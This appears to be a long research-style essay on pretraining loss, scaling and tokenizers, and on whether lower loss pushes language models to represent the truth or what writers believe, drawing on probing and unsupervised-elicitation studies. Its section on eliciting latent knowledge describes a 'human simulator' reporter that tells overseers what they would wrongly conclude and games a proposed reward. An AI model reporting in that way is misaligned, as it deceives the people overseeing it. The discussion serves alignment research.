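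The curve doesn't show which abilities will appear. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's admission of not knowing what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and adds that developers may not be testing for it yet. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So the loss may measure progress well but be of little use for forecasting any particular ability.

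It is also hard to credit the new mathematics to lower loss alone, because many things changed at once. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research within a few months. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. If both are right, the models with the lowest losses also had a different architecture and much more research behind them. They also benefited from newer methods of further training, whose effects the loss of a base model does not measure.

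### How far to trust the curve

The apparent plateau after GPT-4 could be partly an artefact of OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which matters more here than it did for the recent acceleration. GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91 and GPT-4o about 0.904, an improvement of only 0.006 nats. If, for example, the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens and the curve doesn't correct for this, GPT-4o's loss would be equivalent to 0.904 × 0.95, or 0.859 per old token, and the improvement would be 0.05 nats. Comparisons among GPT-4o and later models that share its tokenizer don't have this problem.

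Comparisons of loss between companies are even less reliable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If one company's tokenizer needs 20% more tokens for the same text, its model would have a loss of 0.63 per token when an equally good OpenAI model has 0.76, and 0.63 is below the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and measuring loss per byte would correct most of the difference.

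The sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it. A small sample matters less when the difference being measured is large. If the difference between two models' losses on the same token has a standard deviation of 0.8 nats, and tokens are independent, then the standard error of the average difference over 10,000 tokens is 0.008 nats. That is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o but far smaller than the 0.15 nats between GPT-4 and the recent model. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the true error would be larger, but random error is still unlikely to explain a drop of 0.15 nats.

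The choice of text is a more serious worry. Ord has also objected that recent models' training focuses more on code, so their loss could fall faster on code than on other text. Raschka, who welcomes OpenAI's figures, expects some of the gains from pretraining to come from choices such as how much code to include. A newer model may also predict a fixed sample of code better simply because its training data cover more of the software libraries the code uses.

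Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models by benchmark scores instead of loss, because a model's loss on any fixed text depends on how closely its training data resemble that text. They trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In their experiments, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Much of the progress has therefore come from changes in data, which are also the changes that make losses hardest to compare.

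Some evidence from models with downloadable weights is reassuring. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of their base models on nine datasets of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. Average losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and using one average rather than another made little difference to the results. Losses on individual datasets didn't always agree as well. OpenAI's sample comes from a single company's code, so it may be more like one of those datasets than like a broad average.

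### Equal loss, different ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. One reason is that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures from Kaplan's article. AECI is a general index of capability.

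| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code, so the losses in the table aren't comparable between Claude and GPT models. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for things such as solving problems correctly. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

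These figures show that loss does not determine ability. They are weaker evidence against the idea that small reductions in loss matter, and one comparison supports it. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the training in extended reasoning that o1 and o3 had. GPT-4.5's loss was only 0.028 nats (about 3%) lower than GPT-4o's, but its score was 10 points higher. If most of those points came from the better base model, a 3% reduction in loss raised the score almost half as much as all the further training that separates o3 from GPT-4o. But OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about nine months after GPT-4o and had presumably improved its other training in the meantime, so some of the 10 points may be unrelated to the loss.

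OpenAI's models show a similar pattern over a longer period. On the published curve, thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from further training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The tokenizer change could be hiding some progress in pretraining, but the correction would have to be very large for pretraining to be the main cause of progress in those years.

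Ivanov's study puts a number on this for open models. It covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Their scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

$$\text{score} = a - b \times \text{base model's loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

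after adjusting the losses for differences in tokenizers. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the estimate of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is how fast scores rise among models whose base models have the same loss. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

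The study can't establish that falling loss is responsible for the other 48%. Models with lower loss also tend to be larger and to come from developers with more money, and either could raise scores in other ways. Nineteen models are too few to separate these influences. The formula also assumes that a given reduction in loss adds the same number of points regardless of what further training the model gets. This is doubtful, because a better base model may have more to gain from reinforcement learning. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it. If so, the two contributions multiply, and there is no fixed split between them.

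Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the results carry over to the leading closed models. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly if a cap led developers to put all their effort into other methods.

### Does a nat buy more at the end?

Across a wide range of base models, lower loss is strongly correlated with greater ability. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang, Jinghan Zhang and colleagues compared about 30 public models from different developers. They measured each model's bits per character on recent web text, Python code and mathematics papers, and its average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. In each area, the correlation between the two was about −0.95, and the relationship was close to linear.

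The straight line counts against the strongest version of the last-bits argument, although people often cite this result in support of the argument. On a straight line, a reduction of 0.01 bits adds as many points for a strong model as for a weak one. If late reductions reflected much larger gains in understanding, the line should get steeper as the loss falls. The last points on a benchmark may well be harder to win than the first, so that equal gains in points reflect growing gains in ability. But then the support for the argument comes from a judgement about which questions are hard, not from the correlation.

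In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same data and tested them at many points during training. At the same loss, large and small models performed about equally well. On some tests, including the exam MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then improved. The same pattern appeared with measures that give partial credit, so it wasn't only a side effect of marking answers as right or wrong.

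On these tests, all the improvement in ability came from the later reductions in loss, as the last-bits argument predicts. But ability could start improving at a threshold and then rise in a straight line as loss falls further, and Huang's comparison mostly covered models that had already learned something about the tests. Together, the two results suggest that reductions in loss become more valuable once a model has the basics of a skill, but they don't show that the reductions keep becoming more valuable all the way to the floor.

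The correlation is also weaker among models with similar losses, which are the models that matter for questions about late gains. Suppose benchmark scores across all the models have a standard deviation of 15 points. With a correlation of −0.95, the scores still scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Among a group of strong models whose differences in loss account for a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same scatter would weaken the correlation to about −0.73. If they accounted for only 2 points, it would be about −0.39.

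Later work adds a condition on when such comparisons are valid. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Prasanna Mayilvahanan, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues studied how a model's loss on its training distribution relates to its loss on other text and on benchmark answers. The relationship depended mainly on the training data and the tokenizer, while model size and even large changes in architecture made little difference. So a developer who makes a model larger can expect ability to follow loss along a predictable curve, but only while the data stays fixed, because changing the data changes the curve. OpenAI has surely changed its data many times since GPT-3.5.

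Models can differ in ability even when their loss is as low as possible. Hong Liu, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) using simplified datasets, where they could tell when a model had reached the lowest achievable loss. Training for longer after that point, using a larger model or changing the training algorithm still improved performance on other tasks after fine-tuning. The models had nothing left to learn about the distribution of the text, so the improvement must have come from representing the same predictions in ways that were more useful for other tasks.

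### Which tokens produced the gain

All of these comparisons relate ability to a loss averaged over many kinds of tokens, so they can't show which kinds matter for ability. Suppose that 0.14 of the 0.15 nats of difference in loss between GPT-4 and the recent OpenAI model came from predicting variable names, comments and the company's coding conventions better. Suppose also that the other 0.01 came from working out what the programs do, and that this produced the entire gain in ability. If both parts shrink together as models improve, total loss would correlate perfectly with ability, even though more than nine tenths of the reduction contributed nothing to the gain.

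One can tell the two parts apart by changing one without the other. If a developer trained a model on more code from the same company, its loss on the held-out sample would fall, but the model would not become much better at mathematics. Conversely, Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but a developer subject to a limit on perplexity might look for subtler ways to raise perplexity without reducing ability.

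The closest thing to such an experiment is *Rho-1*, in which Lin and colleagues trained models only on the tokens that seemed worth learning. The models' accuracy in mathematics rose as their loss on the selected tokens fell, but lower loss on the other tokens didn't help. This is good evidence that equal reductions in loss can differ in value. It doesn't show that the valuable tokens are the ones that require inference, because many of the selected tokens may have belonged to standard phrases from worked mathematics problems.

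overfeed.news also reports Pachocki's observation that chain-of-thought reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, doesn't reduce perplexity. If much of the remaining loss on code came from problems that a model could solve by thinking for longer, written reasoning should help it predict the code. The lack of improvement would suggest that little of the loss comes from such problems, or that current models can't use their reasoning for prediction. But Pachocki may have meant only that developers measure perplexity on the base model, before it has learned to reason this way.

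There is better evidence that lower loss brings some ability to compute. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that base models with lower perplexity produce models that can solve more problems without written reasoning, and draganover collects further evidence of the same relationship. This suggests that late gains include computation within the network as well as stored facts, although some architecture changes have the same effect.

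## Whether late training pressure favours the world or the author

A model may get better at answering a chemistry question by learning more chemistry or by learning more about what chemists say. Its loss could fall by the same amount either way. There is a general argument that training should push a strong model towards knowledge of the world, and another that it should push the model towards knowledge of writers.

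### The argument for the world

The boiling point of ethanol affects what chemists, distillers, students and encyclopedia editors write. A model that stores it once can use it to predict text by all of them. Facts help cause beliefs, so writers agree more often than they would by chance. The shortest description of what everyone writes would then be one shared model of the world plus a list of each writer's deviations from it. A network with limited capacity should learn something close to that description.

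Suppose several groups of writers each hold an opinion on a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. Each group is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how many bits each of three methods needs to store all their opinions.

| Groups | Every opinion separately | One group's opinion, and which groups differ from it | The truth, and which groups are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
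| 2 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.04 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.12 | 5.69 |

Storing the truth takes the least space when there are four or more groups. With two or three, storing what one group thinks and noting who disagrees takes less. Storing the truth therefore saves the least space for obscure facts, which few people write about, and a strong model has already learned most of the better-known ones. It saves more for general knowledge, because a rule that predicts the boiling points of thousands of compounds helps predict what many writers say, even if few of them mention any one compound.

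The calculation also assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. Textbooks used to say that the tongue has separate zones for sweet, salty, sour and bitter tastes. If nearly every writer has copied this error, the shortest description stores the error once and lists the few writers who know better as exceptions.

Finally, the argument assumes that training favours truth because truth is simpler than error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematical problems that each appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a generated error. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would assign 50% of the total to the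 correct solution.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59% share. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 49%, so the model did not favour the correct solution. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. In a further condition, the errors varied from problem to problem, with a digit in each problem determining which error appeared. The correct share fell to about 44%, although the correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one that the rule would produce.

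Frequency mattered more than truth when the errors were consistent. When wrong solutions outnumbered right ones four to one, the model preferred the wrong one in 90% of pairs. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier claim that models reject false rules more strongly when the rules take longer to describe. In a better-controlled test, models did not favour the truth more strongly over false rules that required storing more numbers.

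These results support the argument against scattered errors but not against organised ones. Astrology has fairly consistent rules, which a model can learn like those of any other system. However, nothing else in Krestnikov's main corpus depended on whether a solution was right. False beliefs about bridges and medicines have consequences that other people write about, which may give the truth an advantage that the experiment could not detect.

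### The argument for the author

The opposing argument starts from how people produce text. Writers report what they believe, so the facts affect a text only through its writer's beliefs. If this is strictly true, a predictor that already knew those beliefs would gain nothing from the facts:

$$I(\text{facts};\,\text{text} \mid \text{beliefs},\,\text{context}) = 0$$

Here I is the number of bits that knowing the facts would save in predicting the text. A fact that nobody knows and that affects nobody, such as the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died, saves none.

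But a fact can affect text without anyone knowing the fact. Before 1846 nobody had identified Neptune, but its gravity was pulling Uranus away from the positions astronomers had calculated. They published tables of the positions they observed. A model trained only on text from that period could have reduced its loss on those tables by representing an unseen planet. The reduction would have been tiny, since few texts contain such tables.

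The argument's weaker premise is that once a model has learned the common facts, most of what is left to learn is how writers differ. Strong models have kept improving both at recalling obscure facts and at identifying anonymous authors, and nobody has measured which improvement contributes more to late reductions in loss.

Modelling an author can require modelling the world. To predict an excellent chemist's next sentence, a model needs most of the chemistry the chemist would use. Knowledge of the author and knowledge of the world differ mainly where writers are wrong or where nobody knows the answer.

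### An example with two groups of writers

Suppose a writer is about to state whether a claim is true, and the claim is, before we read the text, equally likely to be true or false. Group A writes 80% of the texts on such claims and asserts the truth 95% of the time. Group B writes the other 20% and asserts the truth 30% of the time. A model can recognise the groups by their style.

A model with no other knowledge has a loss of 1 bit. If it knows the truth, it expects the text to state the truth with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82, and its average loss falls to 0.68 bits. If it also uses the group, its loss is

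$$0.8\,H(0.95) + 0.2\,H(0.30) = 0.8 \times 0.286 + 0.2 \times 0.881 \approx 0.41 \text{ bits,}$$

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. Knowing the group without the truth saves nothing, because either group is as likely to say yes as no.

Information about the author therefore reduces the loss by 0.27 bits here, but only for a model that already represents the truth or something equivalent. This suggests that a model may learn the fact first and learn who gets it wrong later.

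"Something equivalent" could be what group A says. If members of group A make their mistakes independently, the answer most of them give is always the true one. Storing "what group A says" then takes a model one bit per claim, the same as storing "what is true". Both models make the same predictions and have the same loss, so we cannot tell from the loss which of the two a model has represented.

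Alternatively, the members of group A might share their mistakes, so that all of them are wrong on the same 5% of claims. If group B's errors are independent of theirs, the losses are as follows.

| What the model knows | Loss if A's members err separately (bits) | Loss if A's members err together (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| The truth and the group | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| What group A says | 0.68 | 0.57 |
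| What group A says, and the group | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When the errors are shared, a model gets lower loss by representing group A's opinion than by representing the truth. A model that already represents this opinion and the writer's group could lower its loss by only 0.005 bits per claim by also learning the truth, which makes group B slightly easier to predict.

Stronger pressure towards the truth would have to come from text that depends on the truth in some other way. If the claim is that a drug works, hospital records could provide this pressure, because patients who take an ineffective drug stay ill whatever group A believes.

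The example also shows why low loss is hard to use as evidence of belief. One possible criterion in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detection, is that a model believes a statement if it has a low loss on a corpus where this requires internalising that the statement is true. In the example, the model never needs to internalise the truth, because knowing what group A says lets it predict the text at least as well.

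### Truth as evidence about the writer

The truth is more useful for prediction when the style doesn't reveal the writer's group. Suppose the model is given one claim from an unknown writer, along with whether it is true. If the claim is false, the probability that the writer belongs to group A drops from 80% to 22%. On average, this information lowers the loss on the writer's next claim from 0.68 to 0.56 bits. The model needs the truth, or a good substitute for it, to infer the writer's group from the claim.

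In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show that this incentive can make a network represent truth. They trained small networks on sequences containing two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute. In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. When there are many possible attributes, distinguishing the two kinds of sequence lowers the loss on the second attribute by H(ρ) bits.

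With ρ at 99%, the saving is only 0.08 bits, but the network learned to use it. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training. After about 7,500 batches, it began to encode the truth of the first statement in a form that a linear probe could read. At about the same time, it became less confident of the correct attribute after a false first statement.

In this experiment, a representation of truth appeared late in training because it helped predict the source. But "truth" here means the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training data. If most sequences had contained the same myth, the network would presumably have encoded the myth as true.

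Ravfogel and colleagues also found that context has a similar effect on Llama 3 8B. After two false sentences, the model assigned the correct completion of the next sentence less than a quarter of the probability it assigned after two true ones. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in natural text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, events labelled "certainly false" appeared together about twice as often as chance would predict. But this label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, and an accurate article can contain many of those.

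### A model that simulates its overseers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, warn against confusing truth with human opinion. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Some plans would leave the diamond safe, while others would let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway.

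To find out which is which, people train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label confidently. Two very different reporters would do well:

- A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out about the room into terms that people understand.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video.

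On the training cases, the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. But if the people who label the cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake. The reporters disagree when a plan is too clever for people to see through. In those cases, the human simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

This is the two-group example with the labellers in place of group A. The diamond case is easier because Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor already represents the theft, which it would have to do to forecast the faked video. The only problem is extracting that knowledge. A language model, however, learns from text people wrote and may never have needed to represent a fact that none of them knew.

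The direct translator also may not be simpler than the human simulator, so training may not find it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating directly. One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

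### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one could try to find a model's knowledge without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs each question with both "Yes" and "No" and records the model's activations for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that a probe cannot simply detect which word came last.

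CCS then trains a probe that turns the activations into probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is. The probe minimises the average of

$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term rules out the solution where both are always one half. The formula doesn't use the correct answers or the model's own answers.

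On ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, a preamble of absurd answers lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower that of CCS. Burns and colleagues warn that a preamble with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, rather than the model imitating the errors.

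One reply to the worry about human simulators is that few features of a language model are likely to have the logical structure of truth. If a strong model had only two such features, one for what is true and one for what people would say, one more bit of information would be enough to choose between them. Questions that no person can answer might provide it, because on them a feature for human opinion should favour neither answer, while a feature for the model's own knowledge should sometimes strongly favour one.

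The experiments could not test this idea, because they used only questions that people can answer. The proposed way of choosing also depends on people knowing when they are ignorant. For example, many people have confidently believed that the tongue has a separate zone for each taste, so a feature that represents human opinion would have given a wrong answer with high confidence.

Logical consistency is also a weak filter. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition that CCS uses. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 whenever the question mentions a cat, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Both terms of the CCS loss would be zero, although the probe's output wouldn't depend on which answer is correct. The feature CCS finds therefore depends on which features are prominent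 in the activations.

### When opinion is more prominent than truth

Prominent features are often features of people. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several related methods on problems with a distracting feature. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation or a change of tense reduced accuracy much less.

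In another test, the methods had to classify political statements as true or false. Nearly all of them produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. We would expect this if the model represents the author more prominently than the truth, at least for political statements. But the model is small by current standards and may not have learned whether many of the statements are true.

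Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by using a model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Simple rules exclude contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning it on the correct ones.

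That is good evidence against the crudest version of the human-simulator worry, in which a model represents only what most people say. It doesn't rule out a model that represents what well-informed people (group A in the two-group example) say, since many articles debunk popular misconceptions.

The method also worked on a question about authors. Given two blog posts, it identified the one by a man about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human judges. It failed when the researchers arbitrarily defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The search finds whatever concept the model already associates with the task, which can concern either the world or the writer.

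### What probes measure

Researchers also train probes on labelled true and false statements and then check what the probes respond to elsewhere. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the expected answer is sometimes false. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained one probe only on conversations with allies, where the true answer and the expected answer are always the same.

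In conversations with rivals, this probe ranked pairs of true and false bits correctly only 0.6% of the time. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked every pair correctly from the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. The first probe had tracked the prescribed answer instead, or something close to it. The game is artificial, since the prompt states the bit and a probe may be reading a copy of it. But the same ambiguity affects any probe trained only on statements where the facts and informed opinion agree, because it could be tracking either one.

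Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied false claims that people once believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They had Llama 3.3 70B play Darwin and other historical characters, and scored how true the model internally represented each claim to be, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning the model to speak in character raised the score of claims its character would have believed by only 0.05, to 0.43. So the model could speak as Darwin without its internal representation of truth changing much.

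This favours the view that a model represents some of the truth separately from the writer it is imitating. But the old beliefs scored 0.43 after a rise of 0.05, so they already scored about 0.38 before the fine-tuning, well above ordinary falsehoods. They may have scored higher because many texts once asserted them, or because they differ in style from the statements used to set the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text.

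Other training moves the representation further. The researchers also found that false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale in models that fine-tuning had made broadly malicious. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that probes often classify false facts as true after fine-tuning has implanted them, although this may be partly because the probes work less well on the formats tested. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that probes capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

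*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant, and drops every question on which this belief differs from the correct answer. Dropping these questions is sensible for detecting lies, but it removes the cases where the model's belief and the truth diverge, which makes it hard to study the two separately.

A better test would use claims that nearly all writers accepted when a model's training data ended but that later studies refuted. Researchers could match them with equally accepted claims that held up. If some feature of the model ranked the refuted claims lower than the others, that feature would contain information about the world beyond what people were saying. Comparing base models of increasing strength would show whether the gap between the two sets of claims grows as the loss falls.

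### What scaling curves add

The fitted curves described earlier put limits on how much models have left to learn and how quickly they will learn it. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, for instance, the finite size of a model like Chinchilla adds 0.08 nats per token to its loss, and making the model ten times larger would remove about 0.044 nats of that. The formula doesn't show which tokens the 0.044 nats come from.

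Fitting the curve more precisely would hardly help. Suppose the 0.08 nats consist of two equal parts, and that a tenfold increase in size cuts one part by 37% and the other by 68%. The total would fall to 0.038 nats, whereas the fitted curve predicts 0.036. This difference is smaller than the error in the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues read from the original plot, so both descriptions would fit the data.

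In this example, the part that shrinks faster provides 65% of the gain, and the slower part makes up 66% of the remaining loss. If knowledge of the world is the faster part, late training is mostly about the world and the remaining loss is mostly about authors. The reverse is true if it is the slower part, but the loss curve is the same in both cases.

### Small loss and strong pressure

A small reducible loss per token can still leave pressure to learn, because it adds up over a text. The central estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is about 0.075 nats per token, which comes to 108 bits over an article of 1,000 tokens.

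The pressure also shrinks more slowly than the loss does. For the biased coin, when the model's probability q is close to the true probability p, the reducible loss is approximately

$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

while the average gradient on the logit is q − p. Cutting the reducible loss to a hundredth therefore cuts the gradient only to a tenth.

Learning depends on whether many tokens push the same parameters in the same direction. Suppose one token in 100 depends on tracking cause and effect, and the model gives the right continuation a probability of one half when it should be certain. These tokens would add only 0.007 nats to the average loss, less than a tenth of the 0.075. But each one would push the model towards the same skill, so the pressure towards modelling the world would be strong and consistent.

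The same 0.075 nats could instead come almost entirely from the wording habits of millions of writers. Training would then push the model only weakly towards modelling the world, and just as consistently towards a general ability to infer an unfamiliar writer's habits from a few sentences.
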